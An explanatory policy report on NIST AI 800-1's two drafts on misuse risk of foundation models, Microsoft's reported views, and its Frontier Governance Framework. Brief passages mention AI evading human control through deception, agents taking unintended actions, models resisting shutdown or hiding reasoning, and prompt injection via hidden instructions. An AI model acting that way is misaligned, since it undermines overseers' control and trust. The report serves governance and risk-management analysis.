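# Microsoft's comments on NIST AI 800-1, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models

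## What is NIST AI 800-1, and what did its first draft ask of developers?

NIST AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, is a set of draft US government guidelines for companies that build large AI models. It covers deliberate misuse, such as using a model to help make a weapon, break into computer systems, or produce sexual images of real people without their consent. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Department of Commerce agency that writes technical standards and voluntary guidance, released the first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025. Microsoft reportedly commented on the first draft, discussing how developers should map and measure misuse risk and how responsibility should be divided among the companies that handle a model. This account of Microsoft's comments comes from a short description and has not been confirmed against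 the letter itself.

### The mandate

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. Section 4.1(a)(ii) directed the Secretary of Commerce to establish guidelines that would enable developers to run red-teaming tests, in which people attack a model or its safeguards to find weaknesses. It also called for guidelines on "assessing and managing the safety, security, and trustworthiness" of dual-use foundation models. The Secretary, acting through NIST's director, had 270 days to do this, according to the annotated text from CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank.

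The work went to the US AI Safety Institute, a body inside NIST, which released the first draft on 26 July 2024, day 270. Three finished NIST documents and a software package for testing AI systems against attack came out the same day, according to the law firm Orrick's notice, *NIST, Department of Commerce announce new guidance to help AI developers* (2024). AI 800-1 was the only one still in draft. It was also the first draft guidance from the institute that the Department of Commerce had made public, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools*.

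Most of the draft covers the broader half of the mandate, assessing and managing risk. Only one of its 21 practices is specifically about red-teaming.

### Which models, and which risks

The definitions come largely from the order, and the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) repeats them in a glossary. A foundation model has broad training data, a wide range of uses and at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. It generally learns by self-supervision, that is, from raw data without human labels. Such a model is "dual-use" if it performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. The order gives three examples:

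- making it much easier for non-experts to design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting vulnerabilities automatically;
- evading human control through deception.

A model that could help with a weapon still meets this definition even if its safeguards make it refuse. Smaller specialised models, including some image generators, fall outside the guidance because of their size, though the institute acknowledged in a footnote that people can misuse those too.

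When the order was new, Paul Scharre wrote in the CNAS annotations that the three dangers were "somewhat speculative" and that the best models of the day showed only early signs of the abilities involved. The cyber danger, at least, is no longer hypothetical. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, NSA and CISA, advises developers to assume that AI agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities".

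Misuse risk is the risk that someone will deliberately use a model to cause harm. Accidents, bias, discrimination and hallucination (a model's confident false statements) are out of scope. The institute held that misuse risk depends on attackers' motives and resources and society's existing defences, as well as the model itself. The second draft centres on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools.

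The terms "mapping" and "measuring" come from an earlier NIST document, the AI Risk Management Framework, which divides AI risk management into four functions: map, measure, manage and govern. Here, mapping means identifying how people might misuse a model. The developer writes up each possibility as a threat profile, which covers the actor, the malicious tasks, the model capabilities that would help and the harm that could follow. Measuring means gathering evidence about how real the danger is. Sometimes that evidence comes from a proxy model, an existing model similar enough to the new one to stand in for it.

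The institute addressed the draft mainly to initial developers, the organisations that first build a foundation model. They are part of the AI supply chain, which includes everyone who builds, hosts, adapts, deploys, distributes or tests a model.

### The seven objectives

Slightly shortened, the first draft's objectives are these:

1. Anticipate potential misuse risk.
2. Establish plans for managing misuse risk.
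3. Manage the risks of model theft.
4. Measure misuse risk.
5. Ensure that misuse risk is under control before deployment.
6. Collect and respond to information about misuse after deployment.
7. Provide appropriate transparency about misuse risk.

The institute defines an objective as "an aspirational outcome". Each objective has two to five practices, which are suggested ways of reaching it. Each practice has recommendations, the details that often determine whether the practice works. Nearly every practice also has a list of documentation, which is information a developer could share with the public or selected parties to show what it did and how well it worked.

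Practice 6.4, on safe harbours for outside safety researchers, illustrates how the draft pairs recommendations with documentation. It recommends that developers publish a policy on how to report a model's vulnerabilities, promise not to sue researchers or restrict their accounts if they follow the policy in good faith, and consider giving vetted researchers a version of the model with fewer safeguards. For documentation, it calls for a summary of the promise and a description of how researchers get that access.

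Developers may depart from the practices. The institute said that some practices would not suit every context and that alternatives might work as well. A developer that uses an alternative can document it and explain why it works at least as well as the original.

The draft's most consequential choice is probably in objective 2, where the institute set no limit on acceptable risk and instead asked each developer to define its own threshold for each threat profile. It asked developers to weigh the model's benefits against the risk when setting the threshold, and to keep refining it as circumstances change, including when the expected benefits grow.

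Other objectives hold the developer to the thresholds it chose. Before building a more capable model, it should combine its estimate of the model's dangerous capabilities with the probability that someone steals the model, and "adjust or halt" development until the result is within its limits. Theft matters because a thief who has the weights (the trained parameters) can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Before widening access, the developer should check again that the risk is within its tolerance and consider leaving a margin of safety, since attackers keep learning after a release. The last safeguard in the draft's appendix is to significantly change the development plan or not develop the model.

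These requests are serious, but their effect depends on a risk threshold that the developer chooses. A company with a high tolerance for risk could follow every practice and still release a dangerous model. It's hard to see how NIST, which has no regulatory power, could have prevented this. The documentation lists are a partial remedy, since outsiders could at least see the threshold and argue about it.

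Once a model is in use, the developer should monitor the channels people use to access it, prepare for incidents, protect employees who report problems and pay bounties for vulnerabilities. These practices suit a model that runs on the developer's own servers much better than one whose weights anyone can download. The developer of a downloadable model can't monitor most uses or withdraw access, so the institute could suggest little more than looking for other signs of malicious activity and taking known misuse into account in the next release.

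Neither draft is binding or carries penalties. The second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), makes this explicit in its first sentence, which has "voluntary guidelines" where the first draft had only "guidelines".

### Public comment and the second draft

US agencies commonly publish a draft and invite public comments by a deadline announced in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. NIST's *Request for Comments on the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's Draft Document* (2024) appeared there on 8 August 2024 and set a deadline of 9 September, 45 days after the draft's release. People could comment by email, by post or through regulations.gov, the government's comment portal. The institute would not accept confidential comments. It promised to post every relevant comment that arrived on time, but did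 not promise to answer each one.

The notice included five optional questions for commenters. The first four covered practical obstacles to meeting the objectives, differences between types of deployment and types of model (text, image, audio), the role of real-world monitoring, and ways to document practices without exposing trade secrets. The fifth was about how the guidance could help the whole supply chain collaborate, including on "the role of both developers and their third-party partners".

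The second draft followed on 15 January 2025, with comments due by 15 March. NIST said in *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* that the revision drew on feedback from more than 70 experts in industry, academia and civil society. The institute kept seven objectives but reworded them, and added a section on the supply chain and appendices on measurement, chemical and biological misuse, and cyber misuse. It also cited a second mandate, a presidential National Security Memorandum of 24 October 2024 that required the institute to issue guidance on testing these models and managing their risks.

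### Where the guidance stands

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 five days after the second draft came out. AGORA, a database of AI policy, describes the order as "now defunct" in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. A later order, reproduced by Counsel Stack, directed officials to identify actions taken under the revoked order that conflicted with the new policy, and agency heads to suspend, revise or rescind those actions as appropriate.

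That instruction to review did not by itself cancel AI 800-1. NIST updated its announcement of the second draft on 4 February 2025, after the revocation, and the page still invited comments until 15 March. The 2024 notice had also cited a statute on NIST's general functions as authority, so the project did not depend on the order alone.

The institute has changed its name twice since. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans to reform it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2025) said the center would stay within the agency and be industry's main government contact for testing. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, quotes a reaction describing the change as a continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name".

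The second name change followed a September 2026 executive order that directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). By October the body was publishing as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. "SI" in recent NIST titles therefore means what "AI" meant before, regardless of how capable the systems are.

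The centre's current tasks still overlap with the old guidance. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists voluntary agreements with developers and evaluations of "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The second draft's two specialised appendices cover the same fields.

NIST's pages show no final version of AI 800-1, no withdrawal and no document labelled as a replacement. Both versions were still on NIST's list of current drafts on 2 March 2026, but this is weak evidence because the list also includes a 2021 draft on bias in AI that NIST finalised the following year. The centre's news listing is better evidence. As of 6 December 2026, its last entry for AI 800-1 was the release of the second draft, almost 23 months earlier. A quiet withdrawal might not appear in either list.

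NIST has meanwhile published work on related subjects. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it sought comments on AI 800-2 until 31 March 2026, and it has since published AI 800-3, on the statistics of model evaluations, and AI 800-4. The draft most closely related to AI 800-1 may be SP 2400-801, presented in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) and open for comment until 22 February 2027. "Uplift" is the help a model gives a person beyond what they could manage without it, which is close to marginal risk. NIST calls SP 2400-801 an initial public draft and gives it a different title and a narrower subject, which suggests that it is a separate document from AI 800-1 despite the similar number.

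The October 2026 practices on incidents deal with AI agents that take significant actions nobody instructed them to take, not with misuse. NIST IR 8621, a report on a workshop that more than 400 people attended on 14 May 2026, does cover harms from misuse, as well as from malfunction and unintended actions, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the report on 2 November. One of the report's areas for future work is clarifying "coordination and responsibilities across model developers, deployers, and users", which is much the same subject as the institute's fifth question to commenters in August 2024.

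## What is known of Microsoft's filing and of its views on misuse risk?

Very little is known about Microsoft's comments on AI 800-1 beyond a short description, which lists their subjects as mapping, measurement and responsibility. The text of the letter was not available for this report, so it isn't possible to say what Microsoft asked NIST to change or why. No source consulted confirms the description, or even that Microsoft filed.

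Microsoft discussed the same subjects in three public documents from the nine months before the first draft. Microsoft (2023) described its safety policies to the UK government on 26 October 2023, shortly before that country's AI Safety Summit. On 2 February 2024, Microsoft (2024) wrote to NIST about the agency's assignments under Executive Order 14110, including the red-teaming guidelines. On 27 March 2024, Microsoft (2024) wrote to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another Commerce Department agency, about models whose weights anyone can download. These documents show what Microsoft thought at the time, and its comments on AI 800-1 may have differed.

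### Microsoft's place in the supply chain

Microsoft trains models, hosts other companies' models in its cloud, and builds products on both. It announced seven models of its own in *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (Microsoft AI, 2026). Its cloud service Microsoft Foundry has offered Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to Microsoft's AI blog. In 2023, OpenAI was developing its frontier models (the most capable of their time) on Microsoft's computing infrastructure, and Microsoft sold access to them and used them in Bing Chat.

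Each role would bring different duties, because each lets a company see and control different things. As an initial developer, Microsoft would have to carry out nearly everything in the first draft, from writing threat profiles to protecting the weights. As a host, it depends on the developer for much of the evidence about what a model can do, but it controls access and can filter requests and answers, watch for abuse and cut off a customer. As a deployer, it chooses what the product is for and who gets it, so it would have to test the finished product and respond to misuse that users report.

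One company can develop a model and another can host it, as with Llama 2, a Meta model with downloadable weights. Microsoft told the UK government that it had turned on its content-safety system by default for the copies it hosted. Meta could not impose that filter on people who ran the weights on their own machines.

Microsoft has since rewritten its internal rules, the Responsible AI Standard, to apply consistently across models, platforms and applications, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*. The trade publication SecurityBrief Asia reported that the revision reflects the company's different roles in developing and deploying them.

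### Finding possible misuse

In both the UK response and the February 2024 letter, Microsoft described mapping as a combination of methods. A team starts with an impact assessment, a written account of the harms a system could cause and the safeguards it needs. Security staff add threat modelling, an analysis of how an attacker might act. Red-teamers then attack the model or product to check whether the suspected harms are real and to find others.

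Microsoft wanted red-teaming of both the base model and the finished application. Attacking the base model helps to show what it can do and how people might misuse it, while attacking the application shows which failures get past the safeguards. The team has to repeat its attempts because a prompt that fails once may work the next time.

By February 2024, Microsoft was also telling NIST that red-teaming was not a panacea and should not be required everywhere. It said that an exercise led by outside experts typically cost $25,000 to $75,000 and that there were not enough skilled people. Microsoft itself required independent red-teaming for high-risk systems, and usually ensured that independence by having the red team report to a different executive from the product team. It asked NIST to publish example criteria for when an organisation should use red-teaming.

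This process covers much more than misuse, since an impact assessment also deals with unfairness and honest mistakes, which AI 800-1 leaves out. Neither document has an equivalent of NIST's threat profile, although threat modelling is similar.

### Testing for it

Microsoft classed red-teaming as mapping because it shows that a failure can happen, while measurement shows how often it happens and whether a safeguard reduces it. In its February letter, Microsoft was much more pessimistic about measurement, telling NIST that the field had no widely recognised way to prove that a test measures what it is supposed to. Benchmarks could mislead because their data were biased or test questions had leaked into a model's training data. Evaluation of abilities that emerge unexpectedly was "currently anecdotal". Microsoft said people should rely less on the results until measurement improved.

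Microsoft's other main complaint was that researchers had concentrated on models and neglected systems, meaning the products built around them. It gave the example of two summarising tools, one for sales tables and one for email. An attacker could hide malicious instructions in the input of either, but no single test input would make sense for both. Microsoft concluded that one standard set of metrics was hard to envision.

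That argument is convincing for ordinary products but weaker for the most serious kinds of misuse. Someone who steals or downloads the weights can bypass a product's filters, so the developer also needs to know what the model can do without them.

The metrics that Microsoft explained to the UK government in most detail don't resolve that question either, because they measure the quality of answers: groundedness (whether an answer matches its source text), relevance, and similarity to a reference answer. Microsoft's separate Bing Chat metrics for harmful content and jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) were more closely related to misuse.

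Microsoft said that progress in measuring chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks had been limited and that companies were relying more on red-teaming. It said that few organisations had the expertise and that much of the relevant knowledge was compartmentalised within government. Microsoft wanted lead agencies to coordinate the work so that a company would not have to approach each specialised agency separately. It also warned that tests involving malware, bioweapons or child sexual abuse material could break the law, and said that policymakers should consider safe harbours.

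Microsoft has continued to seek government partners for testing. It signed an agreement with Singapore on 12 June 2026 to explore ways of testing frontier models, according to *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (Lee, 2026).

### Who should act

The March 2024 letter is the most explicit of the three on responsibility. Microsoft tied it to how a model reaches its users:

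- If the developer publishes the weights, those who use the model take on responsibility for the risks of using it, and the developer can no longer monitor or prevent misuse.
- If the developer or a cloud company hosts the model, provider and user share responsibility.
- If the model never leaves the developer, the developer carries all of it.

"Users" here included both end users and companies building on the model. The scheme is reasonable for an honest company, which knows its product and can test it. The scheme does much less about deliberate misuse, because a person planning an attack won't carry out a risk assessment. The last reliable chance to keep the weights from that person is the developer's decision whether to make them public.

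The letter partly answers this objection. Microsoft recommended assessing risk, including marginal risk, before any release. If a model was no more dangerous than information already on the internet, distributing it widely might add little risk. If wide distribution did increase the risk, a developer could release the model in phases and watch for problems at a small scale first, since nobody can take back published weights.

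Microsoft thought a model's ability to help with CBRN weapons might be so dangerous that it would warrant the same intervention however widely the developer distributed the model. The government could then impose licensing or export restrictions. In other cases, the company favoured voluntary standards, bans on harmful uses and rules for high-risk uses. It wanted the burden to fall on "those best able to bear it", such as companies deploying AI in high-risk settings.

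In the February letter, Microsoft described deployers using documentation from upstream companies to decide what further testing they needed. A company putting a well-tested frontier model into a low-risk product might accept the remaining risk, while one building a high-risk product might run its own open-ended red-teaming. Sharing responsibility this way works only if the upstream documentation is candid and detailed, and the letter set no minimum standard for it.

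Microsoft's position on licensing seems to have narrowed. In October 2023 it supported a globally coordinated licensing regime for developing and deploying highly capable frontier models. Five months later, in a letter about open weights, it gave licensing as one example of what certain dangerous capabilities "could trigger". The difference may be due as much to the letter's subject as to a change of mind.

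Microsoft has since written a white paper with the chipmaker NVIDIA for companies that use such models. The paper offers a shared taxonomy of risks, evaluations and controls, according to *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026).

### The Frontier Governance Framework

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) is the company's procedure for deciding whether a powerful model is safe enough to release. It came out in February 2025, a month after NIST's second draft, but Microsoft traces it to voluntary commitments that the company and fifteen other AI labs made in May 2024, before the first draft. The newest version found, *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), is from February 2026. Both versions cite other NIST documents but not AI 800-1.

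The 2025 version covered three capabilities, each rated low, medium, high or critical. Microsoft left the definitions unchanged in 2026. Shortened, the top three levels are:

| Capability | Medium | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Some help to an expert developing a known threat | Meaningful uplift to an expert with a novel threat, or to a medium-skilled person with a known one | Meaningful uplift to an expert with a highly dangerous novel threat, or much lower barriers for a low-skilled person with a known one |
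| Offensive cyberoperations | Partial automation of low-level attacks, such as phishing, for a low-skilled person | Meaningful uplift to a low-to-medium-skilled person in highly disruptive or destructive attacks | Meaningful uplift to a low-skilled person in exploiting major vulnerabilities, or new and effective strategies for well-resourced experts against hardened targets |
| Advanced autonomy | Software tasks worth a few hours of human work, with human help on complex errors | Varied tasks worth several days of human work, or most coding at expert level | Full automation of AI research and development at a fraction of the labour cost |

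Microsoft may release a model rated low or medium with appropriate safeguards. A model rated high or critical needs further review and enough mitigation to lower its rating to medium or below. If that is impossible, Microsoft says it will pause development and deployment. Executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision on release.

The ratings depend heavily on the word "meaningful", which the framework doesn't define, so two careful evaluators could look at the same results and disagree about whether a model needs more safeguards. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds as flexible while the science is still developing, which is consistent with its doubts about measurement in 2024.

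Microsoft tests models in two stages. In the first, it runs benchmarks of general abilities, such as scientific reasoning, software engineering and planning, as an early warning. It uses only benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70%, because easier ones would no longer separate strong models from one another. In 2025 Microsoft said it intended to move towards testing the dangerous capabilities directly at this stage, and it said so again a year later.

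A model that shows frontier abilities then gets a deeper assessment. Testers attack it and try to draw out everything it can do, for example by fine-tuning it (training it further) or connecting it to tools. They are supposed to account for the resources a real attacker would have. Microsoft also considers marginal risk, taking into account what people could already do with open-weight models. Each evaluation must include a statement of how robust the method is and any concerns about its validity, the weakness Microsoft had raised with NIST in 2024.

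The 2026 revision changed several parts of this process:

- **Capabilities.** Microsoft added loss of control and harmful manipulation, but has set no thresholds for either.
- **Threat scenarios.** It now describes modelling specific scenarios, the actors involved and the technical bottlenecks they face. This is close to NIST's threat profile, though the change log credits new European, Californian and New York rules for the update.
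- **Scope.** The 2025 version applied to models that Microsoft expected to have frontier abilities and to any trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The 2026 version follows the scope of those laws, and adds models that Microsoft fine-tunes with more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.
- **Repeat testing.** Microsoft used to promise a new deeper assessment at least every six months. It now promises one when a deployed model's risk profile changes materially, although the early-warning benchmarks still run every six months.

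The change to repeat testing seems to loosen the requirement, since the deeper assessment now happens only after someone notices that the risk has changed. Under the scope rule, another company's model appears to come under the framework only if Microsoft fine-tunes it substantially, so a model that Microsoft only hosts would be left to Microsoft's broader AI governance programme.

In September 2026 Microsoft also published a draft code of conduct that bars its in-house models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). The code covers human control of the models and doesn't supply the missing thresholds.

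### The 2026 comments on AI agents

Microsoft commented to NIST again in March 2026, on the security of AI agents, which can take actions on a user's behalf. NIST (2026) had asked for concrete examples and recommendations by 9 March to inform future voluntary guidelines. In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a review for the Technology Policy Institute, Wallsten and Lam (2026) counted more than 80 substantive responses and attributed two positions to Microsoft.

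Microsoft argued that NIST should extend its existing frameworks to cover agents rather than build a separate regime. Amazon and several trade associations took the same view. NIST had listed AI 800-1 among the existing foundations, but Wallsten and Lam don't include it among the frameworks these commenters mainly wanted to extend.

The other position, which Anthropic shared, was that existing federal definitions of a security incident don't fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm. Those definitions largely assume that someone has gained access without permission or broken a rule. But an agent might do damage using access its owner gave it, without anyone intending harm. Such a case could fall outside AI 800-1's definition of misuse risk.

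Microsoft's concern with agents extends its 2024 argument that testing a model alone is not enough. Its *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) says that governance now has to cover interactions among models, tools, data and people, and that the company's work increasingly focuses on agents' identities, their permission to use tools, and monitoring what they do.

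## How do the two drafts differ on mapping, measurement and responsibility?

Between the July 2024 and January 2025 drafts, the institute changed its guidance on all three subjects that Microsoft's comments are said to address. It reordered the mapping steps, so the same practice number can refer to different steps in the two drafts. It also stopped asking developers to set a risk threshold for each threat, loosened its advice on who should do the red-teaming, and added a section on everyone other than the initial developer.

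### Mapping

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's first draft considered attackers before the model's capabilities. Under Practice 1.1, a developer would list threat profiles, and under Practice 1.2, it would assess how much harm each attacker could cause if they succeeded. Under Practice 1.3, it would then estimate the planned model's capabilities by comparing it with existing models.

In the second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute put capabilities first by making Practice 1.1 a capability forecast based on proxy models, preferably ones that many people have used and studied. The developer gathers evidence on how often people misuse those models, how useful they are for harmful tasks and how well their safeguards work. The developer then writes the threat profiles (1.2) and estimates the likelihood and impact of each (1.3).

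The first draft's impact assessment already included a recommendation to consider how often attackers might try to misuse a model. In the second draft, likelihood became half of the risk calculation.

The new order ties mapping more closely to evidence, but existing models are a poor guide to an ability that none of them has yet. The institute's main answer in both drafts was to let experts experiment with the model and to test it more often during development when the forecast is uncertain.

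The profiles are more detailed in the second draft. A developer following it sets out the whole chain of tasks that leads to harm and identifies where the model would help. A criminal group attacking companies, for example, might need to find a software flaw, write code to exploit it, break in, steal data and collect a ransom. A model that finds flaws quickly adds little if the group can't write code to exploit them.

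The bigger change is in Practice 2.1. In the first draft, a developer would define a threshold for each threat profile and could publish it as documentation. In the second, the developer identifies the mitigations needed for each dangerous capability and gives evidence that they are adequate. The phrase "risk tolerances" still appears in a few places, but no practice includes setting or disclosing one.

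There is a reasonable case for this change. Nobody can estimate misuse risk precisely, so a numerical threshold may look more rigorous than it is. Engineers can use a list of mitigations to decide what to build, and outsiders could also learn more from an argument for why the mitigations are adequate than from a bare threshold. But the new version loses a commitment made before the test results come in, when the developer has less reason to be lenient.

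The institute also softened some related wording. Under Practice 5.3 in the first draft, a developer that could not manage the risk would decide whether to modify, delay or cancel a deployment. The second draft omits the option to cancel. The final safeguard in the appendix was possibly not developing the model at all, which the second draft changes to "delaying the development of the model". The second draft still includes advice to "adjust or halt" development, but only for the risk that someone gains unauthorised access to the model.

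### Marginal risk in numbers

The scope section of the second draft limits the guidance to marginal risk. The first draft did not use the term but contained much of the idea. Its Practice 1.2 already recommended that developers compare the help a model gives an actor with the "alternative resources that are available to that actor", including other models and digital tools. NIST's statement that the institute had "further clarified" the importance of marginal risk is therefore fair.

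Suppose a criminal group looks for flaws in a popular file-transfer program to extort the companies that use it. The figures in this example are invented. With existing tools, the group exploits four flaws a year, and each costs its victims $5 million, for a total of $20 million. With a new model and no safeguards, the group finds ten flaws, but defenders using the same model fix three of them first. The group exploits the other seven, and the annual loss rises to $35 million.

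Marginal risk = (7 − 4) × $5 million = $15 million a year

Attributing the full $35 million to the model would overstate its effect, because $20 million of that damage would have happened anyway. Ignoring society's defences would also overstate the effect, putting it at $30 million. Both drafts ask the developer to consider those defences and the attacker's alternatives, so a careful developer would estimate the effect at $15 million under either draft.

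The drafts then differ on how the developer judges the risk that remains after safeguards. Suppose its safeguards would prevent one of the three extra attacks, leaving a marginal risk of $10 million. Under the first draft, a developer that had set a threshold of $8 million would have to add safeguards or change its release plans. Under the second, it would have to argue that its safeguards were adequate, but it could decide after seeing the result that $10 million was tolerable. A developer could also revise its threshold under the first draft, but publishing the original threshold would make the revision visible.

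The marginal risk of a capability can also depend on the attacker. In a footnote to the second draft, the institute noted that a criminal organisation and a nation state might use automated flaw-finding differently, and so need separate threat profiles. A state agency with many skilled staff might go from finding 40 flaws a year to 42. The model would help it less than it helps the criminals, although each extra attack might do more damage.

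Real assessments seldom have such convenient numbers. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, which the institute cited in both drafts, proposed six steps for assessing the marginal risk of models with downloadable weights:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Establish how much risk exists without the models.
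3. Establish what defences exist without them.
4. Look for evidence that the models add risk.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Those six studies could still be right, but they could not show on their own that open models had increased the risk.

Kapoor and colleagues also applied the steps to automated flaw-finding. Attackers already had tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program malformed inputs until it breaks. Defenders could use the same tools and also had layered security and rewards for people who report bugs. The researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating flaw-finding with open models, and judged the marginal risk to be low.

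That answer dates from February 2024 and rested on an explicit assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. The method is still useful, but October 2026 federal advice on AI agents and vulnerabilities suggests that the answer is out of date.

Neither draft resolves another difficulty with marginal risk. Both count existing models among the attacker's alternatives, so the baseline rises with each release. Suppose three models come out in succession, and each adds $8 million a year to what the criminals took with the model before it. A developer with a tolerance of $10 million per release could approve all three, and annual losses would rise from $20 million to $44 million. The comparison is right for any single release, since withholding the third model would prevent only the last $8 million. But the guidance doesn't make any developer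 responsible for the total increase.

### Measurement

In both drafts, Practice 4.1 covers tests of what the model can do and Practice 4.2 covers red-teaming of its safeguards. Both drafts also recommend starting with tests that need few resources and might show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, then moving to more resource-intensive ones if the results are unclear or worrying.

The role of proxy models changed between the drafts. Under the first draft, a developer could compare its new model with an existing one whose misuse risks were known. If the two performed similarly on a broad range of tests, the older model's results might be enough to assess the new one. Separate tests of the dangerous capabilities were necessary only if the comparison was inconclusive or suggested significant risk.

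Practice 4.1 in the second draft no longer includes that shortcut. The developer uses proxy models to check its test results against real-world outcomes. If a proxy did well on a hacking test but people got little use from it in practice, a similar score for the new model would be less alarming. This is a better use of old models, but it depends on someone having recorded what happened after their release. Where that record is missing, the institute suggested further tests in a realistic setting.

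In both drafts, the institute acknowledged that the available methods are poor. Each draft lists seven challenges, including the difficulty of imitating an attacker who has more time or rarer skills than the testers. In Practice 4.1 of the second draft, the institute also instructed developers to take the "relative immaturity of some measurement approaches" into account, and it conceded in a footnote that some objectives may be difficult to achieve fully. A developer could read this as a reason for caution or as a reason to discount a bad result. Practice 5.3 supports the cautious reading, since it suggests a larger margin of safety for less certain risks.

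The first draft was stricter about red-teaming. It told developers to "rely on red teams comprised of external experts" who were meaningfully independent of the developer and had no conflicting incentives. It also required developers to verify that a well-resourced red team had failed in order to justify a claim that attackers were unlikely to succeed.

In the second draft, developers choose a red team for its ability to succeed at the task. Independence is one factor to consider, along with expertise, diversity of perspectives and freedom from conflicting incentives, and the institute has dropped the word "external". The developer still evaluates whether the red team can misuse the model, but the institute no longer says what the developer must establish before calling misuse unlikely.

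The looser wording is partly justified because the people who know a model best often work for its developer, and outside experts in fields such as bioweapons are scarce. But it also makes it easier for a company to assess its own work. Microsoft gives its red teams a separate reporting line, which would fit the second draft much better than the first. The change would suit any company with an in-house red team, though, so this doesn't show that Microsoft influenced it.

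One addition to Practice 4.2 made the testing more thorough by suggesting tests of the model without safeguards, with safeguards, and inside a finished product.

#### Appendix C

Appendix C, the second draft's new appendix on measurement, is a catalogue of ways to design a test, organised around five choices:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Where the model works | Written questions, written questions with tools, a computer system, conversations with people, physical experiments, or simulations |
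| How evaluators grade it | Against known answers, with an expert's scoring guide, or by its effect on the test environment |
| How much a person does | The AI system works alone, or a person uses it as an assistant |
| What the result can show | How well the model does a realistic task, or only how it compares with another model or with people |
| How close the task is to real misuse | A close match, a safe substitute, one step of the misuse, a task needing similar skills, or a much easier task |

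The last two choices matter most for interpreting a result. A model that can't find security flaws in short snippets of code probably can't find them in a full-sized program either, so failing an easy test can be good evidence of safety. Passing is much weaker evidence that the model is dangerous, because real software is harder. To learn whether the model would help the criminal group, evaluators would need to test it on real software, ideally used by people about as skilled as the criminals.

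*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) considers a similar case, in which an attacker uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. It examines three sets of tests, HonestCyberEval, BountyBench and CyberGym, in which a model works through such tasks in a controlled environment. None covers the full risk of cyber misuse, but the paper argues that a test can still be suitable if it is specific and realistic enough for a particular scenario and there is no early evidence that it is insensitive or unscientific.

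In the invented example, tests like these could show that the model finds more flaws than older tools, but not that the group would carry out three more successful attacks a year, because that also depends on the group's other skills and on how fast the victims install updates. Appendix C helps a developer choose a test and recognise its limits, but it gives no scores above which a model counts as dangerous. Practice 2.1 no longer includes thresholds, so the developer has to decide both what to measure and how bad a result has to be to count as dangerous.

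The other two new appendices, D on chemical and biological misuse and E on cyberattacks, are meant to help developers, deployers and outside evaluators apply the guidance in those fields.

### Responsibility

Both drafts are aimed mainly at initial developers. In the first draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute reasoned that these developers have the most influence over a model's capabilities, its safeguards and how people get access to it. It added that where a developer shares that influence with a partner, "such as a cloud service provider that leads deployment", the partner has "expanded opportunities and responsibilities" to manage misuse. Other organisations had important roles but were not the draft's focus.

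That sentence about cloud partners is not in the second draft. The institute wrote more generally that developers "may share responsibility with downstream actors", and added a section on eight groups in the AI supply chain:

| Group | Main steps suggested | Most relevant objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Compute providers, such as cloud companies | Protect model weights in proportion to the risk | 3 (protect the model) |
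| Model hosting platforms | Set terms of service, and monitor and report misuse | 6 (monitor), 7 (disclose) |
| Companies that adapt models, build applications or deploy them | Start from the developer's information and manage the risks of their own product | All if necessary, especially 5 (mitigate) and 6 |
| Distribution platforms, such as app stores | Set terms of service, add safeguards and monitor misuse | 6, 7 |
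| Outside evaluators and auditors | Supply independent evidence and help set standards for audits | 1 (identify), 4 (measure), 5, 6 |
| Academics and other outside researchers | Develop better safeguards and ways to measure risk | 1, 4, 5 |
| Government agencies | Study sensitive risks, enforce the law and share information | None named |
| Users and the public | Report misuse and flaws in models | None named |

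The section is best read as a list of suggestions. In its introduction, the institute says that these groups "should" put appropriate processes and mitigations in place and "should also collaborate", but since the whole document is voluntary, even "should" is only advice. When the institute turns to each group, it nearly always writes "can". For example, compute providers "can implement" security practices, and hosting platforms "can adopt" terms of service. The section sets no minimum for any group and gives no rule for deciding who goes first where several could act.

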